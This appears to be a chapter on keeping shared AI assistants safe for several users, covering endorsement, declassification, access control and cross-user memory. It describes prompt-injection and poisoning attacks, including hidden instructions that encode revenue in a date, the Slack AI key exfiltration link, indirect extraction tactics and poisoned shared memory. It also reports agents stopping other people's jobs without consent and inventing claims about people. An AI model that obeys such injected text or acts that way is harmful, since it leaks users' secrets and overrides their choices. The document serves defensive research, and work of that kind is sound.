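People can reasonably endorse data that nobody has checked for truth. A password checker has to accept a stranger's guess as input to a trusted comparison, although the guess may well be wrong. Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, describe an auction in which Bob treats Alice's bid as trustworthy, even though she chose it to suit herself, because the auction is secure whatever she bids. Neither endorsement would justify using the data for any other purpose.

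Maya's endorsement makes the bank details acceptable for paying this invoice, though the account may still belong to a fraudster. If the small print also contains an instruction to pay future bills automatically, her approval gives that instruction no extra authority. To keep the endorsement narrow, the software can leave the writer set unchanged and store a separate record of who endorsed which exact value, for which action and until when. If the assistant tries to pay a second invoice into the same account, the engine finds no matching record and asks for approval again.

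Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built, uses a broader kind of endorsement. When the user endorses a stored email, the software relabels the whole email as trusted, so the planner can read it and act on it freely. In the researchers' example, an email contains ten tasks that each need a consequential action, and one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement also covers everything else in the email, including an eleventh task in text too small for the user to notice.

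Kolluri and colleagues decided not to offer a similar blanket release for private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The same argument seems to apply to endorsement, since a supplier's email may be good enough for planning a delivery but not for making a payment. A compromise would be to show Maya the ten proposed actions and let her endorse those together. She would still get only one request, and the rest of the email would stay untrusted.

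### Tom can lend only Tom's authority

Letting Tom's endorsement raise the invoice to the writer set {Tom} gives him no new power, because he could already retype the account number in a message of his own, which would have that writer set. But if his endorsement could raise the invoice to Maya's level, he could type any account number he liked, endorse it and spend her budget, bypassing the rule against him ordering payments.

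So an endorsement should make data count, for the stated use, as if the endorser had written it. If $e$ is the endorser and $A$ is the set of people with authority over the action, the engine's test becomes

$$\{e\} \subseteq A, \quad \text{that is,} \quad e \in A.$$

For the payment, $A$ is {Maya}, so Tom's endorsement does not unblock it. Maya has to endorse both the decision to pay and the account number, because the engine checks both. If Orla had sent a settings file for the code, Tom's endorsement would be enough, because $A$ would be {Tom}. An action that needs both Maya's and Tom's authority needs an endorsement from each.

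Chong and Myers build a similar limit into their labels. Every claim about who influenced some data has an owner, and other people credit the claim only if its owner may act for them. Suppose an owner $o$ claims that only the people $w_1, \dots, w_n$ influenced the data. From the point of view of another person $p$, the possible writers are

$$\text{writers}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{those who can act for } o \text{ or for some } w_i & \text{if } o \text{ can act for } p,\\ \text{everyone} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

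If Tom labels the invoice as Maya's work, the label counts only as Tom's endorsement. Maya has not authorised him to act for her, so as far as she is concerned, anyone could have written the invoice.

They also require that the decision to endorse be trustworthy, though the data need not be. A model that has read Orla's email can't endorse her invoice and can only refer the matter to Maya, because the email may have influenced the model's decision.

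### Five grounds for endorsement

Asking Maya every time would be slow, and a company can accept data on other grounds. Each of them can fail:

| Ground | Why the engine accepts the account number | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the owner | Maya approves this payment to this account | She doesn't read the request, or can't tell whose account it is |
| Fixed validation rule | The invoice is under £500 and matches an open order | A fraudster learns the rule and sends several invoices for £499 |
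| Agreement with an independent source | The number matches the company's supplier register | Somebody updated the register from the same false invoice |
| Signature | Orla's key signed the invoice | A thief has the key, or Orla signed a mistyped number |
| Prior delegation | Maya has let Tom approve payments of this kind | Tom approves something she never had in mind, or lets somebody else use the power |

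Only the first ground involves a new decision by Maya. The others rely on a decision somebody made in advance, and the limit on authority applies to that person too. If the validation rule is in code Tom owns, he can edit it until his invoices pass, which lets him control payments without endorsing any invoices. Maya or somebody above her therefore has to control the rule.

A fixed rule also certifies only what it checks. For example, Zhou and colleagues' bibliography agent can't save an invented reference, but it can save a genuine database record that contains a mistake.

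How much a second source adds depends on where it got its information. Suppose a false account number gets past each of two checks 5% of the time. The chance that it passes both is

$$P(\text{passes both}) = P(\text{passes first}) \times P(\text{passes second} \mid \text{passes first}).$$

If the checks are independent, this is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second merely copies the first, it is still 5%.

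Delegation can give authority to people the delegator didn't intend. In Chong and Myers's model, the right to act for somebody is transitive, so if Tom can act for Maya and a contractor can act for Tom, the contractor can act for Maya. Maya should therefore specify whether Tom may pass on the right to act for her.

### Endorsing an answer because it is short

A fixed rule can also endorse data when the data carries very little information. FIDES can make a quarantined model answer in a fixed format, and Costa and colleagues add the format to the answer's label. They rank a yes/no answer below a choice from a fixed list, and both below free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes/no answer affect a consequential action but block untrusted free text from doing so.

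A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but the bits add up over several answers. Suppose the assistant goes through twenty unpaid invoices and asks the quarantined model whether each is due today. The answers determine which of $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sets of invoices gets paid. Twenty-seven such answers are enough to specify any eight-digit account number, because $2^{27}$ is about 134 million and there are only 100 million such numbers.

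The format labels don't record this total. When software combines two pieces of data, it joins their labels, and joining a label with itself changes nothing, so data that depends on twenty yes/no answers can have the same label as data that depends on one. A designer who wants to limit an outsider's total influence has to count the answers separately.

Even a one-bit answer can give an outsider too much control. Suppose the planner asks the quarantined model, "Has Maya approved this invoice?" The model reads Tom's note and answers yes, and the assistant pays £20,000 to a stranger. The number of bits limits how many outcomes an outsider can choose among, but not how bad the worst one is. It is safer to check whether Maya would be content with every option. If she would be content with either a Tuesday or a Thursday delivery, the assistant can use Orla's email to choose between them, but it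 can't use the email to decide whether to pay, because Maya would not be content with both outcomes.

### Robust declassification

An attacker who can't order a disclosure may still exploit one that somebody else has ordered. Suppose Maya has told the assistant to send the team a file called "budget summary" every Friday. If Tom can get the salary plan copied into that file, the assistant will send it to him by following Maya's instruction.

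Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a property that rules this out. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain that an attacker must not be able to affect what a system releases or whether it releases anything. In their example, a program publishes a secret $z$ if a condition $x$ is true. An attacker who can set $x$ controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can copy a different secret into $z$ controls what it releases. If the property holds, an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches.

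Chong and Myers turn this into a condition for people who don't trust one another. In a simplified form with sets, let $N$ be the people whom the release newly allows to read the data. Then

$$N \cap (W_{\text{data}} \cup W_{\text{decision}}) = \varnothing,$$

where the two writer sets list everyone who could have influenced the data and everyone who could have influenced the decision to release it. Nobody who gains access may have had a hand in either.

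Applied strictly, the condition is too severe for an office. If Tom asks why there is no money and Maya is happy to tell him about the raises, his question has still influenced her decision. Chong and Myers describe a similar case in which a customer pays a fee and then chooses one of two files to download. The customer's choice determines which file the system releases, so the release isn't robust, even though the seller doesn't mind which one the customer takes. Myers and colleagues handle such cases with *qualified robustness*, which lets an attacker influence a release only through data that the program has explicitly endorsed. The seller can endorse the choice between the two files, and Maya can endorse Tom's question as a reason to release one particular answer.

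### Transparent endorsement

Endorsement needs its own limit, because people can supply data that they can't read. Suppose a rival supplier has sent Maya a confidential quote for £9,000, and Orla writes, "Our price is £100 below the lowest other quote you have." A helpful assistant might look up the rival's quote and enter Orla's price as £8,900. If Maya endorses that figure as Orla's offer, Orla undercuts her rival by £100 without knowing the rival's price. Once Orla learns her own winning price, she can work out the rival's quote too.

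Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, give essentially this example, with a bidder who submits another bidder's sealed bid plus one. They also describe a password checker that labels the guess as secret. Faulty or malicious code could then pass in the stored password as the guess, and the checker would let in someone who doesn't know the password.

Their remedy is *transparent endorsement*, under which a program may endorse data only if the people who supplied it could read it. The limit concerns the supplier of the data, not the person who approves it. If $W$ is the writer set of the data and $R$ is its reader set, the condition is roughly

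$$W \subseteq R.$$

If Orla types £8,900 herself, she is the only writer and can read it, so Maya may endorse it. The figure the assistant calculated has both suppliers as writers, but only Maya may read both sources, so it fails. The invoice Tom forwarded passes because Orla and Tom can both read it.

Robust declassification requires data to be trustworthy enough before a program releases it, and transparent endorsement requires data not to be too secret when a program endorses it. Cecchetti and colleagues call the combination *nonmalleable information flow*. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, define it as the requirement that an attacker who can alter data without reading it gains nothing over one who can only insert their own values.

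Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that if a program passes their type checker, a reviewer needs to consider only what an attacker could do at the points where the program endorses or releases data. This holds even when the people involved distrust one another. The result would be very useful for a shared assistant, but the proof is for programs in a small language, and it doesn't cover the judgement of a person who reads a request and clicks "approve".

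### What an approval prompt must show

Orla's invoice may have influenced anything the model writes, so the facts on which Maya decides should come from ordinary software. For a payment to Orla and for a reply to Tom about the budget, the prompts might show:

| | Payment to Orla | Reply to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Account number from an invoice that Tom forwarded; author unconfirmed | Uses Maya's salary plan; written in answer to Tom's question |
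| Effect | Pays £20,000 to an account the company has not used before | Sends the exact text shown below |
| Recipients | Whoever holds the new account | Tom, who can't currently read the plan |
| What approval covers | This payment only | This message only |

Robust declassification explains why the second prompt needs to show the exact text. Tom's question led the assistant to write the reply, and the wording of his question may have determined how much of the plan the reply reveals. If the prompt only said "Answer Tom's question about the budget?", Maya would be approving a disclosure that Tom had partly designed, without seeing what it revealed. She should see the full reply, and the software should send it without letting the model rewrite it.

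With transparent endorsement, the software can compare the account number's writers with its readers before the first prompt reaches Maya. It can do the same for any price. If the assistant calculated Orla's price from a rival's quote, the software should ask Orla for her own figure instead of asking Maya to approve the calculated one. Maya also needs to be able to read whatever she approves, which transparent endorsement doesn't guarantee.

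Some of this information is easy to produce. Approval requests under Microsoft's sample Teams policy list the channel members who aren't already allowed to read the message. The list uses user IDs, which a developer would have to turn into names before most people could use them. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of prompts to future work, but they suggest showing labels and the data's origin, since attackers can't manipulate the labels.

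The prompt also has to reach the right person. Many approval dialogs appear to whoever is using the agent. If Tom is using it, his click endorses the payment on his own behalf, not Maya's, however well the prompt is designed. The software has to send the request to Maya's account and wait for her response.

### How carefully do people check?

Agents can make many of these requests. In Kolluri and colleagues' simple tasks on simulated websites, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action would have asked about three times per task on the GitLab site and between 1 and 1.7 times on the Reddit site. Tasks that go wrong can produce more requests. In most of the researchers' failed runs on another benchmark, the agent kept attempting actions that the policy didn't allow.

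Kolluri and colleagues warn that constant requests make people careless, but the studies they cite are from 2011 and 2016, before agents of this kind existed. Microsoft likewise argues that human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance". Neither reports how often people approve an agent's requests without checking them. Their concern is plausible, but a company can't tell from it how much protection Maya's approval provides.

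A high approval rate would not show carelessness, because most requests are legitimate. If 10 requests in 1,000 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who always clicks "yes" approves 100%. To detect carelessness, a company would have to plant bad requests and measure the share that people approve.

Small tests of this kind can't prove much. If the company sent Maya twenty fake payment requests with wrong account numbers and she caught all of them, she might still miss about 14% of such requests in general. Someone with that miss rate would catch all twenty about one time in twenty, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. She might also be more careful if she knew that some requests were tests.

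The same kind of test could compare one broad endorsement with several narrow approvals. Kolluri and colleagues count endorsing a ten-task email as one request and approving the tasks separately as ten. Maya has to read all ten tasks either way. She might read a single list more carefully because it interrupts her only once, or she might skim it and miss a task she would have noticed in a separate prompt.

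## How is one principal's information kept from another?

Maya shouldn't have to approve every reply the assistant gives Tom. A designer can settle most cases beforehand by deciding what the assistant does with her salary plan while Tom is in the conversation. The assistant could leave the plan unopened, open it while software tracks who may read anything the assistant writes afterwards, or open it and rely on its own discretion.

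### Keeping the plan out of the context

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that software should check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives a document to the model. If $P$ is the set of people in the conversation and $R(d)$ is the set who may read document $d$, the model may receive only the documents for which

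$$P \subseteq R(d).$$

When Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob, it can use only information that both Alice and Bob are allowed to read. If Bob copied Charlie on his email, the assistant can use only what all three are allowed to read.

Their main example shows why inspecting the finished reply isn't enough. Bob emails Alice to ask her to suggest a day for a meeting. His email contains hidden instructions for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. The assistant finds a figure of $7 million and drafts a reply offering 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it. A filter that searched for revenue figures would also miss the leak. But the assistant couldn't have encoded the figure in the date if it had never opened the revenue report.

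This is the strongest protection of the three, and it uses permission lists that most companies already keep, though Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that those lists can be wrong. The assistant can use only information that the least privileged person present may see. Bob presumably can't open Alice's calendar, so a strict reading of the rule would stop the assistant from suggesting any day. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let Alice consent to the use of a document when she is there to review the draft. If the assistant sends emails by itself, it has to leave the document out. Asking Alice before the assistant opens a file also gives her a better chance of noticing the attack, since a reply about a meeting doesn't obviously need a revenue report.

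The same rule applies to training. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents, the model may later repeat or paraphrase them. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore give the model only to people who are allowed to read every document in its training data. A model trained on all the company's documents might then have no permitted users, and one trained only on documents open to every employee would learn little about specialist work. Their solution looks for a large group of people who can all read the same large set of documents. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product includes an early version of it.

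### Reader sets in an inbox and a group chat

Tracking readers lets the assistant use a private file and restricts where the results can go. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but may not see them yet. Nobody is attacking anyone, but an agent that has read both emails might helpfully tell Marco the numbers. The reader set of anything it writes is

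$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\},$$

so the software won't let it send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}, \text{Marco}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\},$$

and the reply could go out. Priya isn't in either result because she can't read Marco's email, so the agent couldn't copy her on the reply without asking Alex.

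The label depends on what the agent has read, regardless of what it writes. This catches a figure disguised as a date, but it also blocks a harmless message such as "Thanks, I'll reply on Monday". Handling each email in a fresh context avoids this problem, because a reply based only on Marco's email has the reader set {Alex, Marco}.

Now suppose Maya and Tom are in a group chat with the assistant, and Tom asks whether the team can afford Orla's invoice. Everyone in the chat will see the answer, so its reader set must include both of them:

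| What the assistant has read | Reader set of its answer | Where the answer may go |
|---|---|---|
| The chat and the spending limit Maya shared | {Maya, Tom} | The group chat |
| The chat and Maya's salary plan | {Maya, Tom} ∩ {Maya} = {Maya} | A private message to Maya |
| The chat and Tom's private notes | {Maya, Tom} ∩ {Tom} = {Tom} | A private message to Tom |
| The chat, the plan and Tom's notes | {Maya} ∩ {Tom} = ∅ | Nowhere |

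In the second row, the assistant can still help, for example by warning Maya privately that the invoice and the raises won't both fit. In the last row, it has read so much that it can't answer anybody unless Maya or Tom lets it share some of that information.

These sets don't depend on who asked the question. If Maya asks in the group chat how much will be left after the raises, the answer still has the reader set {Maya}. She may have intended to tell Tom, or she may have forgotten that he is in the chat, so the assistant should answer her privately or ask whether she wants Tom to see the answer. The check covers only the current members, but someone who joins next week may be able to scroll back and read the message.

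### The Slack AI leak

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed in August 2024 that a person's own private conversation can leak too. To answer a question, Slack AI searched messages in the person's private channels and in all of the company's public channels, including those the person had never joined.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user kept an access key for another service in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace posted an instruction in a public channel that had no other members. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search brought both messages into one context, and the model followed the attacker's instruction. Its answer included a link to the attacker's website with the key hidden in the address, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the user's private channel,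 which would have made the attack hard to trace.

Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members are meant to be able to search all public channels. Slack (2024) deployed a patch the next day, after PromptArmor published its report. It called the circumstances "very limited and specific" and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not explain in its statement what the patch changed.

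Slack was right that the user could read both messages. A check on participants would have let the assistant load them, because the user was the only person in the conversation. Reader sets would also have allowed the answer, since it went only to the user. The leak came through a link in the answer. Microsoft suggests that software treat a link to any website not on an approved list as a public channel, which would bar such links from an answer containing a private key.

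### Relying on the model's discretion

A model that uses its own judgement can make distinctions that labels can't. It can recognise that "Thanks, I'll reply on Monday" reveals nothing confidential, or that Tom is allowed to know about a hiring freeze but not about the salaries behind it. Nobody has to maintain labels, either.

Keeping information private gets harder as more people join a conversation. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, points out that with $K$ private facts and $N$ recipients, all $K \times N$ pairings of fact and recipient have to be appropriate. If a model judged each pairing correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have only a 30% chance of making no mistakes with ten facts and twelve people, because $0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes MuPPET as 562 invented workplace chats in which an assistant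 speaks for one user and remembers earlier private conversations with them. The models leaked substantially more in groups than one-to-one. They might leak more or less in real groups, since the chats are scripted and the benchmark scores a single reply.

Someone who wants the secret can also avoid asking for it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a detailed prompt that told an agent to check who was asking, request consent from the person concerned and wait for a reply. It worked well against invented emergencies and forged consent, which extracted only 2% to 3% of the private items. The researchers then tried three less direct approaches. In Maya's office, they might look like this:

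- Tom creates a shared budget page with an empty section on staff costs and asks the assistant to fill in its part.
- He lists a mixture of true and false guesses about raises and asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones. Whatever it leaves must be true.
- He emails the assistant asking for a reply of only "completed", while a separate shared page tells it to write down the details.

None of these attacks looks much like a request for information, so the agent often didn't begin the consent procedure. The attacks extracted between 44% and 76% of the private items. They contain no false system messages or orders to ignore earlier instructions, and a colleague with ordinary access could try them.

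### A separate model that approves releases

Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, combines labels with a model's judgement:

1. The system registers each private record with its owner and the people who may receive it. It can take this information from the mail or file system.
2. If the agent wants to share a record with somebody else, it can use a special tool to ask the owner for consent.
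3. Ordinary software intercepts every attempt to write or share something, even if the agent thinks it is just tidying a page. It checks whether the recipient may have the private records that could have influenced the text.
4. If not, a separate model compares those records with the proposed text and answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It doesn't see the conversation, so Tom can't persuade it that he has a good reason.

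These are the percentages of private items that leaked:

| Attack | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Delete the wrong entries | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Split the request across two channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

(For the last attack, one passage in the paper gives the consent prompt's figure as 38.5.)

The separate model makes the system usable. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked everything to recipients without permission, the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, partly because the simulated owners never answered requests for consent. When they let everything through, the first attack extracted 24.9% of the private items. The paper proves that FlowSeal keeps private records from unauthorised recipients, but the proof doesn't cover mistakes by this model. Tom can also partly influence the proposed text that the model reads,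 and the researchers excluded prompt injection from their tests.

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent prompt. But it was much worse than the other defences at sharing information when it should. In a test where owners agreed whenever the agent asked, it delivered 32.7% of the records, while the others delivered 61% to 86%. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, but it asked only about a quarter less often than with the others, so that probably isn't the whole explanation. Even if Maya had agreed to tell Tom about the raises, FlowSeal might well not have delivered the information.

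In the tests, FlowSeal protected one person's records from outside requesters. The tests didn't cover an assistant that holds secrets for both Maya and Tom, which would need sets of permitted readers instead of FlowSeal's three fixed levels. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate from the deletion attack was 34.7% under a different defence and zero under FlowSeal. The trial counted only facts that appeared word for word.

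### What Tom can work out

Some leaks get past reader sets because each message is allowed and the secret comes from comparing messages, or from noticing what is missing.

Refusals are the simplest case. Suppose Tom asks every month whether any raises are coming. In March the assistant says no, and in April it says that it can't discuss pay. Tom now knows there is a plan. A filter that substitutes a standard refusal only when a draft contains a secret has this weakness, and so does the consent prompt, which in one case has the agent tell the requester, "I am waiting for a direct reply from the data subject." To avoid it, the assistant has to give the same answer whether or not there is anything to hide. If $t$ is what Tom may know, $m$ is Maya's private information and $r$ is the reply, the condition is

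$$r(t, m) = r(t, m') \quad \text{for all } m, m'.$$

An assistant that never discusses pay with Tom meets this condition. FlowSeal's checking model has instructions to block text that confirms or denies a private fact. If it blocked only true statements, Tom could have the assistant post a series of guesses and see which one was blocked.

Meeting times are harder, since the assistant has to say something about Maya's calendar to be of any use. If it offers Tom Tuesday and Thursday but never Wednesday, he may conclude that she is away on Wednesdays, and after six weeks he may guess why. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, measure this kind of leak by how far an observer's beliefs move. If $b_k$ is the probability Tom gives to Maya being busy in slot $k$, and he starts at one half for every slot, the leak is

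$$\sum_k \left| b_k - 0.5 \right|.$$

If the offer makes Tom certain that she is free on Tuesday and Thursday and 90% sure that she is busy on Wednesday, the total is $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4$. The assistant can reduce this by offering only two of the suitable times, so that he can't tell whether she is busy on the other days. But then it may leave out the only time that suits everyone.

Totals can reveal individual figures. Suppose Maya lets the assistant tell the team that its salaries came to £412,000 in June. One engineer joins in July, nobody else's pay changes, and the assistant reports £470,000. The team can subtract one total from the other to find that the newcomer earns £58,000. Software would correctly label both totals as Maya's, and she approved both releases, but she didn't consider what they would reveal together. A rule against totals for small groups wouldn't help, because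 both totals cover the whole team. Rounding to the nearest £50,000 would help, since the team would see £400,000 and £450,000 and could conclude only that the newcomer earns less than £100,000. Otherwise, somebody has to compare each new total with everything the assistant has already released.

### What to tell Tom

When the assistant declines to pay Orla, it can usually give Tom a true reason that doesn't involve Maya's secret. Tom has no authority over payments, so the assistant can say, "Payments need Maya's approval, and I've asked her." It would say the same if there were no salary plan. To make sure of this, the designer can have the assistant check authority before it checks the funds, so that it doesn't need to open the plan to handle Tom's request.

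If Tom asks whether the raises are the problem, the assistant can reply that it doesn't discuss other people's files, whether or not they contain anything relevant. If he wants to know more, it can ask Maya what she is willing to tell him.

It seems acceptable for the assistant to withhold Maya's information from Tom but not to lie to him, even though a lie would sometimes protect her better. If the assistant said that the bank's system was down, Tom would stop asking, but he might pass the story on to Orla or waste an afternoon on the bank's helpline. He is also one of the people the assistant works for. An assistant that lies to Tom for Maya could just as well lie to Maya for Tom, so neither could rely on what it told them. The company can tell everyone in advance that the assistant keeps some things confidential, but it can't very well announce that the assistant makes things up.

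True statements can mislead too. Suppose the spending limit Maya shared shows £25,000 left, but she has set that money aside for raises. Tom asks whether the team can afford another order from Orla. If the assistant has read the plan, quoting the limit would be accurate but would lead him to spend money meant for the raises. It could tell him that the shared figure is only a limit and that Maya has to confirm any order, provided it says this every time. It should also tell Maya privately that Tom is relying on the old figure, so she can lower it. An assistant that had never opened the plan would quote the figure in good faith, but Tom would be no better informed.

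### Would separate agents be safer?

The company could give Maya and Tom separate agents and let only Maya's open the salary plan. Tom's agent couldn't reveal a plan it had never read. The protection comes from the different permissions rather than from each agent having only one user. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 leaked more when it talked to one user alone.

The two agents still have to talk to each other. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, notes that when each person has their own agent, secrets leak in this dialogue. In Zou and colleagues' scheduling test, no agent could see another's calendar, yet every model gave away information about its user's availability. Keeping quiet also had a drawback. If Maya's agent doesn't say that moving her Wednesday appointment would be very disruptive, the others may decide that she should be the one to move.

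Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured the cost to coordination more directly. In their 77 scenarios, several people want more from a shared resource than it can supply. Either one coordinator serves everybody, or each person has a separate agent. These are results for three of the four settings, in percent, when the separate agents could send each other messages:

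| Task (and score) | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, separate | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (best possible value achieved) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code before a deadline (best possible value achieved) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic (success rate) | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

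In the fourth setting, a group placed a shared food order or made a booking, and one member had a particular request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Many of these failures came from agents acting too soon. In the group orders, the request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but it was in that agent's context before the order was placed in only 47% to 67%. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were just run again.

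Maya would worry more about agents interfering with other people's work or making unfounded claims about them. When sharing a computing budget, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, though Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, more than half of the runs with the two Claude models included a claim about a person that the agent had no basis for. A Claude model judged both consent and invented claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. If Tom's agent invented Maya's approval, her agent or the payment system would need to check it, just as they would if Tom had typed it himself.

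Paliskara and colleagues measured the group's performance but not confidentiality. Their coordinator received everyone's requests in one context, which a company may want to forbid. The gap in the table is therefore an estimate of how much performance the group loses when requests are kept separate, which a company can weigh against whatever protection separation gives.

Better organisation can remove much of that loss. In the computing-budget test, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator, which apparently didn't have those instructions. Opus 5's agents also did better there when they couldn't message each other, probably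 because they could still read shared patient notes.

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a standard way for such agents to cooperate when no single person controls them all. Each agent announces what it intends to do and which files or other resources it will use. Software reports any overlaps, and people settle the disputes that remain. In one test, three agents reviewing code took a total of 27 seconds this way, compared with 132 seconds when a person coordinated them one after another. But the announcements can reveal one person's information to another person's agent. If Maya's agent announces that it is about to edit a salary plan, Tom's agent learns that the plan exists.

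For Maya and Tom, shared notes may be safer than conversation between their agents, since software can control who reads each entry. Maya's agent could read the salary plan and post only a spending limit, and Tom's agent could work within that limit without seeing the reason. Tom could still probably guess the reason if the limit fell by £30,000 the day after a pay review.

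## What happens when the agent remembers across users and sessions?

An agent with memory saves notes from one conversation and loads the relevant ones into the context of another. People then don't have to repeat themselves, but safeguards that work within one conversation may fail in the next. If Maya's and Tom's agents share notes, those notes may still be in use months later, when nobody remembers who wrote them.

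Suppose that in early March Tom tells the shared assistant to always use the bank details in Orla's latest email, because she is changing banks and he is tired of correcting the records. Three weeks later, a thief gets into Orla's mailbox and sends an email with a new account number. Maya, who has authority over the budget but has never heard of Tom's rule, then asks the assistant to pay Orla's invoice. The assistant finds its note of Tom's rule, takes the account number from the latest email and pays the thief.

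By then, the note may no longer show who wrote it. If the assistant condensed a week of messages into "Supplier payments: use the bank details in the latest email", Tom's wish looks like company policy. The summary should have the writer set of everything the model read to produce it, but a memory that stores only text can't record that set.

The assistant has also applied Tom's rule to Maya's requests. An assistant with one user can apply a saved preference to every later task, since the same person set the preference and the task. With two users, it needs a record of whose requests the preference covers.

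A permission can also end while the memory remains. Suppose Maya lets Tom read the salary plan during a hiring round, and the assistant saves a summary for him. When she removes his access in April, he can no longer open the file, but the summary is stored separately, and the file's permissions don't control it.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests attacks that save something in one interaction and take effect during a later, unrelated request. Leading agents were vulnerable to these attacks even when they resisted most attacks within a single interaction. Reusable skills, which are procedures an agent saves for later tasks, were more vulnerable than conversation history or ordinary memory. Tom's rule about bank details is much like one of these skills.

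### Cross-user poisoning

In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied what they call *cross-user poisoning*, in which one user's message changes what a shared agent later does for another user. The message looks like an ordinary request or a helpful house rule. The researchers first tried the attack in their own chat server, with no outside users, on two working agents, Continua and ElizaOS. Continua had safeguards against one user's instructions affecting another, but the researchers got round them and made it put a link chosen by the attacker into another user's reminder. ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency to another user's account.

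To measure how often such attacks work, they took 111 single-user tasks from existing benchmarks, covering flight bookings, office work and Slack, and divided each task among several simulated users. These users saw only the messages about their own task, while the agent saw everything. An attacker sent a message, and the other users then carried on with their work. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three settings:

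| Model | No filter | With a filter for injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8 | 6.8 |

The smallest model was the hardest to poison, possibly because it is worse at carrying any instruction from one task to the next. All four models date from 2025, so poisoning rates may be quite different for newer ones.

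The same models resisted ordinary prompt injection well. In the Slack tasks, standard injections worked on Claude Sonnet 4 only 1% of the time, while cross-user poisoning worked 98% of the time. Defences built for one user train a model to distrust instructions in documents and tool results, but in cross-user poisoning the instruction comes from a user, whom a group assistant is supposed to obey. A detector that flagged every user instruction would block most of the legitimate work along with the attack. The system recorded who wrote each message, but Patlan and colleagues argue that models give more weight to broad roles such as "user" and "assistant" than to individual people.

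The effects also lasted. When the agent handled five tasks at once, at least one attack succeeded in about 59% of the Slack sessions and 86% of the office sessions. In most of those sessions, the attack affected four or all five tasks, even though the attacker had stopped writing.

As a remedy, the researchers had a small model sort users into groups by task, and let the agent see only the history of the group it was serving. No attack then succeeded in any setting. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 81.3% to 66.7% on Slack tasks, partly because the small model sometimes put people in the wrong group and the agent couldn't see messages it needed. On office tasks, the rate rose from 72.0% to 75.1%.

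The perfect security result depends on the attacker and the victims working on different tasks. Patlan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent attacks within a group. Tom and Maya both deal with Orla's invoices, so the small model would probably put them in the same group, and Tom's rule would still affect Maya's payment. To prevent this, the system has to check whether Tom is allowed to set rules for payments.

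### False claims in a team's memory

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested a different kind of poisoning, in which the malicious insider is an AI agent. Three agents debate a multiple-choice question over two rounds, and the system saves successful debates for the team to consult later. The insider helps the team answer an early question correctly, but adds a false claim that supposedly applies only to a later question. Because the team answered correctly, the system saves the false claim along with the rest of the debate.

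The table gives the percentage of questions on which the attack changed a correct team answer to the wrong one the attacker wanted, using a small model, GPT-5.4 nano:

| Type of question | False claim made directly in the debate | False claim in memory, attacker absent | False claim in memory, attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3.6 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 18.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
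| Medicine | 11.9 | 49.3 | 79.1 |

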